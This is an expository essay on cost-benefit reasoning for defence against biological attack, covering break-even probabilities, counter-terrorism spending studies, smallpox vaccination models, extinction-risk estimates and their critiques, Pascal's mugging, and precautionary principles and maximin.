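Suppose the country could buy a defence that costs C dollars a year. An attack would cause a loss of L, and the defence would remove a fraction r of the risk, by making the attack either less likely or less harmful. If the probability of an attack in a given year is p, the expected loss is p × L, and the defence saves r × p × L of it. The defence pays when the saving is greater than the cost:

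r × p × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives

p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. In the invented port city, it was $20 million divided by half of $100 billion, or 1 in 2,500.

A national programme might cost $1 billion a year and halve the risk of an attack that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million for each death, the loss from the attack is $1 trillion, so the break-even probability is $1 billion divided by half of $1 trillion, or 0.2 percent a year. Economists get figures like the $10 million from what people will pay to reduce small risks, not from putting a price on any particular person. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

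| Annual probability of the attack | Most that the programme is worth each year |
|---|---|
| 0.02 percent | $100 million |
| 0.2 percent | $1 billion |
| 1 percent | $5 billion |
| Certainty | $500 billion |

An official who thinks the probability is 1 percent has a good reason to spend the $1 billion. If he follows Cheney and treats the 1 percent as a certainty, he should be willing to spend up to $500 billion, a hundred times what the programme is worth.

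The formula is useful under deep uncertainty because it does not require an exact probability. Two experts who put the probability at 1 percent and 20 percent should both support the programme, and two who put it at 0.01 and 0.1 percent should both oppose it. Experts need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.2 percent.

The formula needs the cost, the loss and the fraction of risk removed, and the loss can vary enormously with the attack. *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack*, by the CDC researchers Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid (1997), used an analogy with insurance to justify preparing for attacks on a suburb of a major city. It estimated the loss for every 100,000 people exposed at $477.7 million for brucellosis and $26.2 billion for anthrax. If a programme cost $100 million a year and halved the loss from an attack that exposed 100,000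 people, its break-even probability would be 42 percent a year for brucellosis and 0.8 percent for anthrax.

### Mueller and Stewart on counter-terrorism spending

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, applied the method to American spending after September 11. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they found no estimate of the likelihood of an attack in official documents beyond words such as "high" and "imminent". They also criticise DHS for often adding two scores for a possible target, one of up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and one of up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target with 70 points on the first score and none for likelihood would rank above one with 40 and 20, whereas multiplying the scores would put the first target last.

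By 2009, federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the September 11 attacks. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older measures and a more watchful public removed half of the risk, and that the extra spending removed another 45 percent. They then calculated how often attacks would have to succeed without any of these measures for the extra spending to pay for itself.

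| Loss from each attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed for the spending to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A car bomb in Times Square | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | About five every six years |
| $1 trillion | A nuclear bomb in a port | One every six years |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | One every 30 years |

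Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was excessive, even though their assumptions favoured it. Their 45 percent figure was generous, and they left out private security, airport delays and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Only the nuclear attacks come close to justifying the money, and Mueller and Stewart argue that anyone who fears those should spend it on securing nuclear material instead of guarding buildings.

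The same argument would lead a person who fears biological attack to favour biodefence, which costs much less than $75 billion a year. The $57 billion that Leitenberg counted comes to about $7 billion a year if it was spread over eight years. If that spending halved the risk of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, the break-even probability would be 1.4 percent a year, or about one attack every 70 years. The median expert in Lugar's survey gave a "major" biological attack about a 2 percent chance each year, which is above the break-even probability. But if the experts took "major" to mean 1,000 deaths, the loss would be $10 billion, and the spending would pay only if there were at least 1.4 such attacks a year.

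A budget that performs poorly overall can also include good programmes. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) calculated that the FBI's counter-terrorism work, which cost about $3 billion a year, would pay for itself if it removed 90 percent of the risk and prevented one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years. They accept that some people will find this plausible.

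A programme that passes the test can still be a poor use of money. At its break-even probability, the hypothetical $1 billion programme saves 100 lives a year on average. Mueller and Stewart cite an expert group's estimate that spending $2 billion on immunising and feeding children could save more than 1.5 million lives, though few of those children would be American.

### Are attacks rare because the defences work?

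Defenders of the spending can reply that few people die from terrorism in the United States because the government spends so much to prevent it. Mueller and Stewart (2021) describe this objection in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, along with the claim that terrorists may learn from experience and become more destructive. The number of deaths under the present defences can't show whether the spending is justified, because the formula requires the probability of an attack without the defence in question.

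The plots police uncovered are some evidence of what would have happened otherwise. By 2014, Mueller and Stewart had counted 54 cases since September 11 in which Islamist terrorists had planned or carried out violence in the United States, killing 19 people. Some plotters wanted to destroy airports or topple large buildings but seemed incapable of it, and others planned little more than putting a grenade in a rubbish bin. There were also few plots in the months after September 11, before the new security measures were properly in place.

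This is a good reply for small attacks. It is weaker for a biological attack that kills 100,000 people, because one such attack would do more harm than all 54 plots together would probably have done. If such an attack happened once in 70 years, most twelve-year periods would not include one.

### Attackers who switch targets

A defence may lead a terrorist to attack somewhere else. Analysts who treat an attacker's choices as fixed, as DHS did in its event tree, will then overestimate the defence's benefit. BioWatch is a federal system of air samplers meant to detect biological attacks. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), it can help only if a large attack happens where the samplers are and uses one of the diseases they test for. An attacker who avoids those places gains as much as if the system did not exist.

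The break-even formula can account for attackers switching targets if r is the fraction of the whole country's risk that the defence removes, not just the protected city's. Suppose a defence costs $1 billion a year and would stop 90 percent of attacks on the cities that have it, and an attack anywhere would cost $1 trillion. If attackers never switch, the break-even probability is 0.11 percent a year. If four out of five of the attackers it would have stopped instead succeed in an unprotected city, the defence removes only 18 percent of the risk, and the break-even probability rises to 0.56 percent. It is hard to estimate how many attackers would switch, but an analyst can calculate how many would have to switch for the defence to cost more than it saves. Medical stockpiles that can reach any city have less of this problem.

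### Counting lives instead of dollars

Some harms from an epidemic, such as grief or the loss of trust in public places, have no market price. An analyst can raise the loss L until the advice changes and then ask whether anyone would defend that figure. This shows people how large a loss they would have to believe in to change the advice, though it doesn't settle what the harms are worth. When the defence itself can kill, the analyst may not need to put a value in money on the harms, because the lives the defence might save can be compared directly with the lives it might take.

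Smallpox vaccine occasionally kills people. In 2003, while the American government was offering it to health workers, Bozzette, Boer and colleagues compared the deaths the vaccine would prevent with the deaths it would cause (*A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*). They modelled attacks of several sizes and used past outbreaks in Europe and North America to estimate how the disease would spread. The model predicted that if officials waited for an attack, then isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts, about 300 people would die from an attack on a building and about 55,000 from the larger of two attacks on airports.

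Vaccinating health workers in advance would kill 25 people across the country, according to the model. It would save lives on balance if the probability of the building attack was above 22 percent, or if that of the large airport attack was above 0.2 percent. Both thresholds follow the same reasoning as the formula for money. The 22 percent threshold implies that early vaccination would save about 114 lives in a building attack (25 ÷ 0.22), and the 0.2 percent threshold implies that it would save roughly 12,500 in a large airport attack (25 ÷ 0.002).

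Vaccinating the public as well would kill 482 people, and Bozzette and colleagues found that it would be justified only at a much higher probability of attack. A single building attack would kill about 300, so vaccinating everyone would kill more people than it saved even if the attack were certain. The large airport attack would kill 55,000, so the threshold is at least 482 divided by 55,000, or 0.9 percent, and higher if the vaccine didn't prevent every death. Bozzette and colleagues favoured vaccinating health workers unless the likelihood of any attack was very low, and the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely.

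The vaccine does its harm once but protects for years, so the relevant probability is the chance of an attack during those years. If the protection lasted five years, a 22 percent chance over that period would equal about 5 percent a year, and a 0.2 percent chance about 0.04 percent a year. Someone who expects a small attack must think an attack much more likely than someone who expects a large one before recommending the same vaccine.

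A person deciding only for herself has less to gain from vaccination than the country does, because she doesn't count the people she might otherwise infect. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a CDC model of this choice, concluded that most members of the public would refuse the vaccine before an attack. In one of its cases, an attack with 1,000 initial victims had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, which gave each of about 290 million Americans roughly a 1 in 3 million chance of being one of those victims. The probability of attack affected the decision more than anything else in the model.

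Doctors had weighed the same risks before, when terrorism was not a consideration. According to *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, some argued in 1971 that routine vaccination of American children had become more dangerous than smallpox, and their arguments influenced that year's recommendation to stop vaccinating them routinely.

### Many programmes that each pass

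Suppose four agencies each propose a programme that costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of the $1 trillion attack. The annual probability is 1 percent, so each proposal easily passes when considered alone. But once the government has paid for one of them, only half the risk is left for the next to reduce.

| Programme | Share of the original risk it removes | Break-even probability |
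|---|---|---|
| First | One half | 0.2 percent |
| Second | One quarter | 0.4 percent |
| Third | One eighth | 0.8 percent |
| Fourth | One sixteenth | 1.6 percent |

The government should pay for three programmes and refuse the fourth, even though the fourth is as effective as the others. This assumes that each programme halves the remaining risk. If two of them would catch the same attackers, the later one is worth even less.

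Programmes against different catastrophes can also compete for money. A family with an income of $50,000 might reasonably pay $5,000 a year to remove any one of twelve serious dangers, but it can't pay $60,000 to remove them all, and each payment makes the next a greater sacrifice. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. They considered bioterrorism alongside nuclear terrorism, climate change and very deadly viruses, and counted only the damage to consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) extended the model to deaths.

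The break-even formula is therefore more useful for rejecting programmes than for choosing among those that pass. Officials still have to compare the remaining programmes, starting with those that save the most per dollar.

### Aversion to very large losses

Expected loss treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as equivalent to losing $1 billion for certain. Most people are risk averse and would pay more than $1 billion to avoid the gamble. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, argue that officials spending public money should instead be risk neutral, as the US Office of Management and Budget requires, and base their decisions mainly on average estimates rather than pessimistic ones. They also consider a study for DHS that valued a life at about $7 million and suggested doubling that for deaths from dreaded causes. Doubling the loss would halve the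 invented programme's break-even probability to 0.1 percent. But one attack on the scale of September 11 every 20 years would justify the $75 billion of extra spending only if the loss were counted as about 17 times as large.

Risk neutrality is easiest to defend when a country can spread the loss among its people. Economists usually explain risk aversion by the greater value of each dollar to someone who has fewer, and they often represent this with a logarithmic scale. On that scale, if a country with an income of $30 trillion loses $1 trillion and everyone bears an equal share, the loss counts as only about 2 percent worse than its dollar value. This kind of risk aversion therefore hardly changes the break-even probability for an attack of that size. If the country lost half its income, the loss would count as 39 percent worse, and this extra weight grows without limit as the loss approaches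 all of it.

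## Very small probabilities of very large losses

Expected-loss reasoning protects officials from Cheney's mistake because a smaller probability justifies a smaller response. This protection weakens as the possible loss grows. The hypothetical $1 billion programme breaks even at an annual attack probability of 0.2 percent if the attack would kill 100,000 people, and at 1 in 5 million if it would kill a billion. Nobody can tell whether the real probability is above or below 1 in 5 million. An official who does the multiplication correctly will therefore tend to fund the programme whenever he can't rule the attack out, as an adviser arguing from possibility would have recommended.

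### When the largest attacks count for most

Some kinds of disaster consist of a great many small events and a few enormous ones. Analysts often describe them with a power law, in which the chance that an event kills more than x people is

x^(−a)

where a is a number they estimate from past events. At a = 0.5, one attack in ten kills more than 100 people, one in a hundred kills more than 10,000, and one in a thousand kills more than a million. An attack ten times as large is only about 3.2 times less likely (the square root of ten). Each tenfold range of sizes therefore adds about 3.2 times as many expected deaths as the range below it.

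| Deaths in the attack | Chance that an attack is this size | Deaths added to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 68 percent | 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.2 percent | 68 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.07 percent | 2,160 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.007 percent | 21,600 |

An analyst who leaves out attacks that kill more than a million people gets an average of about 1,000 deaths per attack, and one who sets the limit at a billion gets about 32,000. No attack has come near either limit, so the average depends on the worst attack the analyst is willing to imagine. This happens whenever the exponent a is below 1. At a = 1.5, each tenfold range of death tolls adds only about a third as many deaths as the range below it, so the largest attacks hardly affect the average.

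A distribution is *fat-tailed* if extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued from the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that the tail is so fat that the average death toll is infinite. Corral (2020) disputes this in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*. No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the tail must end somewhere. A reader of the forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* fitted a power law with a cut-off to pandemic data and got much lower probabilities for the worst cases.

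### Estimating the chance of extinction

The largest possible loss in the formula is human extinction. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimated its probability in three ways.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie began with an informal survey taken at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05 percent chance for a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought these answers were probably subjective and unreliable.

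They also used a risk assessment of American research on potential pandemic viruses, which put the chance of an accident causing a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries. Then they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives an extinction risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million a year.

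Their last method used a power law. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, they set the exponent at 0.5, which gives an attack about a 1 in 70,000 chance of killing more than 5 billion people. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks that large would lead to extinction, and got an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war gave 5 in 10 million.

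The historical record gives reason to distrust the terrorism figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie get their rate of one attack a year from a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and such lists include hoaxes and attacks that hurt nobody. If those 42 had followed the power law, we would expect about four to have killed more than 100 people, and the chance that none did would be about 1 percent. None did, and only the anthrax letters killed anyone. The power law may still describe the rare attacks that kill people, but those happen much less than once a year.

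Millett and Snyder-Beattie then supposed that the world spent $250 billion over a century on better health systems, which would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percent of its value. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, or roughly 10^16 years of life. Dividing the spending by the expected years saved gives a cost of 12 cents to $1,600 per year of life. Spending the same money against smaller attacks would cost at least $250,000 per year of life, so they concluded that governments should invest more in preventing the worst cases.

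This argument does use probability. If a government will pay $100,000 for a year of life, the programme is worth its cost when the chance of extinction per century is above 1 in 40 million. Dividing Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates by a hundred would reverse the advice only near the bottom of the laboratory range. But with no record of extinctions, it is hard to see what evidence could persuade anyone that the chance was below 1 in 40 million.

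Millett and Snyder-Beattie also tried discounting the future, so that later lives count for less. With the survey figures, the programme was still competitive with ordinary health care. With the other estimates, each year of life saved cost between $110,000 and $16 million, and they accept that health care would then be a better purchase.

### Thorstad's corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully, but he disputes how many there are likely to be. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent chance of extinction each century from all causes, close to what several writers who worry about extinction believe. A civilisation that escapes a plague this century may then be destroyed by something else in the next, and its expected future is about four centuries, not ten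 thousand. Thorstad also thinks that spending today is unlikely to reduce risks in distant centuries, so he counts only the reduction in this century's risk.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life, Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Cost after Thorstad's two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05 to 2 percent | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 |
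| Laboratory research | 0.00016 to 0.008 percent | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power laws | 0.005 to 0.014 percent | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad miscopied the lowest survey figure as 0.5 percent, so he printed $1,000 where the table has $10,000. His benchmark is the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100. None of the corrected figures is that low, but the survey figures would still be cost-effective by the standards of a rich country's health service.

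He adds that the future population may be much smaller than 10 billion. Some demographers project that if birth rates stay low, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Together they would live roughly 2 trillion years, one five-thousandth of the total that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

One reply to Thorstad is that the risk of extinction may be temporary. If there is even a 1 percent chance that it drops to almost nothing after this century, the expected future is at least 10^14 years of life, about 25 times what he allows. He mentions this possibility but largely sets it aside. This reply restores much of the original argument, but it does so by multiplying a small chance of a safe future by that future's enormous length, which is the step in dispute.

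Thorstad has a simpler objection to the probabilities themselves. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023), he says that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for them, and that an unlikely catastrophe can be far less probable than people who think in thousandths suppose. Even readers who reject all his objections need not make preventing extinction their top priority. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that preventing extinction may be as valuable as its advocates claim and still not be the most cost-effective choice, since smaller disasters also reduce the number of future people.

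### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman described a case in which expected loss has no upper limit, using climate change as his example.

1. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so analysts have to estimate the spread from limited evidence.
2. The true spread may be wider than the estimate. Allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely than a single bell curve would, and further evidence never removes the effect completely.
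3. People lose more and more from each further drop in what they have to live on, and the loss grows without limit as they approach having nothing.
4. If the loss grows faster than the probability falls, each worse outcome adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the total is infinite.

Suppose there is an endless series of possible outcomes, each ten times as bad as the last and five times less likely. Each outcome then contributes twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total is infinite. If each were twenty times less likely than the last, the contributions would halve at every step and the total would be finite. When the total is infinite, any measure that reduces the risk seems worth any price, and cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

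William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about which distributions to use, but that his conclusion holds only under limited conditions. The third step is easy to doubt, because if extinction were infinitely bad, people would give up nearly all their income to reduce its probability by one in a trillion, and nobody does. Any limit on the loss makes the total finite, though the total may still depend heavily on the limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particulars.

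### Pascal and the mugger

Extremely large stakes cause trouble for expected-value reasoning even when they are finite. In a short dialogue published in 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon, so he asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth more. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger raises the offer until even a minute chance that he is honest, multiplied by quadrillions of happy days, is worth more than the wallet. Pascal follows expected value and hands it over.

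Pascal could have replied that larger promises are less believable. If a promise ten times as large is less than a tenth as likely to be kept, the mugger gains nothing by raising it, just as the largest attacks stop mattering when a is above 1. But Pascal would have to be sure that his disbelief grows that fast, however large the promise.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed how hard it is to avoid the problem. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. The trade looks excellent, so she accepts, and he offers to multiply the years by ten again for another 0.1 percent cut in her chances. She dies that night after 50,000 swaps, which have left her with about one chance in five billion trillion of an inconceivably long life.

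She is reckless if she accepts every swap, and timid if she stops at some point, because she is then refusing ten times as much life to avoid a tiny extra risk. She can avoid both only by denying that a series of improvements leads to something better than the starting point. A timid official would have a similar problem with epidemics, since above some size he would have to stop caring much whether an attack killed ten times as many people.

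Hayden Wilkinson defends following expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. Someone who is timid in the usual way gives less weight to extra good the more good there already is. Before choosing between two options today, she might therefore need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, although neither option can affect them. Wilkinson finds this harder to accept than recklessness. His argument shows that timidity has strange implications, but giving the mugger the wallet still seems just as strange.

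Bradley Monton instead argued in 2019 that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. He reasoned that expected value is a good guide to gambles that people face many times, but that a person has only one life and will almost certainly never win a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. He put his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest annual estimate is tens of millions of times higher, so Monton's rule gives a government no reason to dismiss it.

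The rule is less clear for individuals. Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to the $250 billion programme. On the lowest laboratory estimate, and assuming each dollar does equal good, the gift has about a 1 in 16 quadrillion chance of preventing extinction. By Monton's threshold, the donor should ignore that chance, and so should every other donor, although 250 million such gifts would pay for the whole programme.

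### When the argument may be wrong

Critics can also ask how far to trust a minute probability in the first place. Suppose a report calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

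P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. A flawed argument doesn't make the catastrophe certain, so the risk from a flaw is the product of the two chances. That is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all the risk therefore comes from the possibility of a mistake.

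A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the leading journals do. Specialists make mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected one of the reactions.

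Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared might create *strangelets*, hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One analysis put the chance at less than 2 in a billion a year for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 percent. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but observers could exist only on a planet that had survived. In this case, their correction lowered the estimate to below one in a trillion a year.

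Defenders of the colliders sometimes gave far smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. That figure makes no practical difference to the total probability of disaster for anyone who thinks the safety argument has even a small chance of being flawed.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is hard to estimate. If it is one in a thousand, the total probability of catastrophe is about one in a million, but if it is one in a million, the total is only 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use, and someone who picks one because catastrophe "could happen" is arguing from possibility again. One objection is that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil in case that destroyed the world. They reply that, without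 a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite this argument to show that uncertainty about extinction is not reassuring. The argument raises extremely low estimates, but it hardly changes the median answer in Lugar's survey, about 2 percent a year, and it would lower a forecast close to certainty.

### One percent and one in a billion

The economist Gernot Wagner argues in *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters* that treating one percent as zero would be just as wrong as Cheney's doctrine. Scientists' upper bounds on the chance of a strangelet disaster, he writes, run from 0.002 percent a year down to 0.0000000002 percent, and he would weigh this risk against the benefits of the colliders without treating it as a certainty. He compares it with the risk from an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, large enough to end civilisation,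 which arrives once every 50 to 100 million years. Testing a way to deflect one would cost $2 to $3 billion, which Wagner thinks is worth spending.

The arithmetic supports him on asteroids. If such an impact killed all 8 billion people, the average toll would be 80 to 160 deaths a year, and preventing them would be worth about $1 billion a year at $10 million per death. If the annual risk of the same disaster were one in a billion, the average would be eight deaths a year, and if it were 1 percent, the average would be 80 million.

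His ranking of strangelets below asteroids is less secure. His highest strangelet bound, 1 in 50,000 a year, is at least a thousand times the asteroid's probability, so strangelets look negligible only if one trusts the lower ones.

An estimate of 1 percent a year can still be useful if there is a modest chance that the argument behind it is wrong. It can also be partly checked, because an event with that annual probability will probably happen within a century. No human record could distinguish an annual probability of one in a million from one in a billion. The larger estimates for AI-enabled attack are high enough to allow some checking. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, suggests that AI might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. That estimate may be wrong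 by a large factor, but a government could act on it without assuming that an attack would cause human extinction.

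## Precautionary principles and maximin

A government that accepts GovAI's figure of 1 percent a year can compare it with the break-even probability of any defence, but one that trusts no such figure has to decide in some other way. Many people would tell it to follow the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry". The principle grew out of bad experiences with pollution and dangerous products. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger until scientists had established a link with lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

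### Three strengths of precaution

The philosopher Neil Manson showed in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that the many versions of the principle have the same three parts. They describe a harm, state how much one must know about whether an activity would cause it, and prescribe a remedy. Changing any part produces a different principle.

| Version | Harm | Knowledge required | Remedy |
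|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Serious or irreversible | Some evidence, short of certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to wait |
| Strong | Any threat to health or the environment | Some reason for suspicion | Whoever creates the hazard must show that it is safe |
| Catastrophe | Catastrophic | The harm is possible | Prevent it, however unlikely it is |

Suppose a university wants to open a laboratory to study a dangerous disease, and somebody might steal a sample. A government that follows weak precaution will not reject better locks on the grounds that nobody has proved that thefts happen, but it can still consider what the locks cost. The Rio Declaration of 1992, the best-known statement of this version, covers only "cost-effective measures". The expected-loss adviser in the port city could agree to all of this, since she never required certainty.

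Under strong precaution, the university has to show that the laboratory is safe. This version comes from the Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998. It does not require absolute certainty, which no laboratory could provide, so somebody has to decide how much proof is enough. A clear advantage of shifting the burden is that it gives the university a reason to investigate the laboratory's safety, which it may prefer not to do if the laboratory counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

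This advantage disappears when the hazard comes from an enemy, because terrorist groups don't apply for licences. Saddam Hussein did bear the burden of proof before the invasion of Iraq, but he had no good way to meet it, as Stern and Wiener point out. Officials would have suspected him of hiding more weapons if he had disclosed some, and accused him of stonewalling if he had said he had none.

Under the catastrophe version, the laboratory stays shut if a stolen sample could start a pandemic, however improbable that is. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* quotes a formulation that applies if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe. Somebody therefore has to explain how the catastrophe would happen, but not how likely it is. Manson objected that the remedy might cause a catastrophe too. If the laboratory never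 opens, its scientists will not develop a vaccine that might have stopped a natural pandemic. The government would then have to keep the laboratory shut to prevent one catastrophe and open it to prevent another.

### Maximin

Some philosophers formalize precaution as *maximin*, the worst-case rule from the port city example, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. It requires a ranking of the outcomes but no probabilities. Suppose a country expects an attack with either disease A or disease B, and it can afford either a vaccine against disease A or extra hospital beds, which would help with both. The diseases and the expected deaths below are invented.

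| Policy | Attack with disease A | Attack with disease B | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the vaccine | 10,000 | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Add hospital beds | 40,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

A planner who follows maximin adds the beds, because the worst case is then 50,000 deaths instead of 51,000. This choice saves 1,000 people if the attackers use disease B, but leads to 30,000 more deaths if they use disease A. The beds lead to fewer deaths on average only if disease B is more than 30 times as likely as disease A.

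Suppose a new study lowers the 51,000 to 49,000. The planner then switches to the vaccine, although nobody has learned anything about which disease the attackers will use. A 4 percent change in one cell reverses the choice, while the 30,000 deaths in the other column had no effect on it.

A related rule, *minimax regret*, avoids this result. For each policy, the planner works out how many more deaths it could lead to than the best policy for the same disease. The largest possible difference is 30,000 deaths with the beds and 1,000 with the vaccine, so she buys the vaccine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers prefer this rule as a version of precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome, so maximin is the right version even when that means giving up large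 benefits.

The best-known attack on maximin was a response to John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who did not know what position they would have in society would use maximin to choose its basic principles. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that she can take only if she flies. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so maximin requires her to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much she prefers the Chicago job. Harsanyi wrote that under the same rule nobody could ever cross a street or get married.

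Harsanyi's basic objection to maximin was that it makes behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely misfortune, however small its probability. If the chance of a crash is low enough, flying ought to become the better choice, but under maximin it never does. A mayor who applied the rule to biological attack would permanently close the city's underground railway because somebody could release a pathogen there.

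### Gardiner's conditions

Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when. Drawing on Rawls, he limited maximin to cases that meet three conditions:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
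3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.

He also counted only outcomes that are in some sense realistic. Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet the conditions, since crash rates are well known and she cares a great deal about the better job.

Biological attack comes close to meeting maximin's condition that reliable probabilities be unavailable. JASON thought that nobody could validate a model of such an event, and Danzig thought no sound calculation was possible. But a planner may still know enough about the likelihood of an attack to choose a policy. Bozzette's smallpox study, for example, required officials only to judge whether an attack was more or less likely than a threshold. An official might be confident that the annual probability is below 5 percent, and under maximin she would have to ignore that.

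How much there is to gain above the guaranteed minimum depends on the precaution. A university gives up almost nothing by locking its freezers, but it may give up a vaccine by closing the laboratory. A country that spends $75 billion a year on security gives up whatever else the money would have bought.

Almost everyone would call an epidemic that kills 100,000 people unacceptable, but the condition about unacceptable outcomes also requires the minimum that maximin guarantees to be acceptable. In the port city, the worst outcome was 10,000 deaths without the programme and 5,000 with it, and no council would accept either. Most defences against biological attack reduce the harm without ruling it out, so they don't meet this condition. Destroying a stock of a dangerous pathogen that nobody needs would come closer, because nobody could then steal the pathogen.

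Requiring outcomes to be realistic excludes far-fetched disasters, but it brings back the need to judge likelihood, as the port city's worst-case adviser had to do when choosing which outcomes to consider.

Harsanyi would say that maximin is reasonable only where it gives nearly the same results as expected utility (expected loss with the benefits included). He would be largely right. Suppose a cautious policy is certain to be worth 90 points, and a risky one is worth 91 without a catastrophe and minus 10,000 with one. The risky policy offers little to gain and a great deal to lose, as Gardiner requires. It has the higher expected value only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 10,000. Above that, both rules favour caution, and a chance far below it may not count as realistic. Gardiner's rule is still useful to someone who can't name a probability, but it is less of an alternative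 to probabilistic reasoning than it appears.

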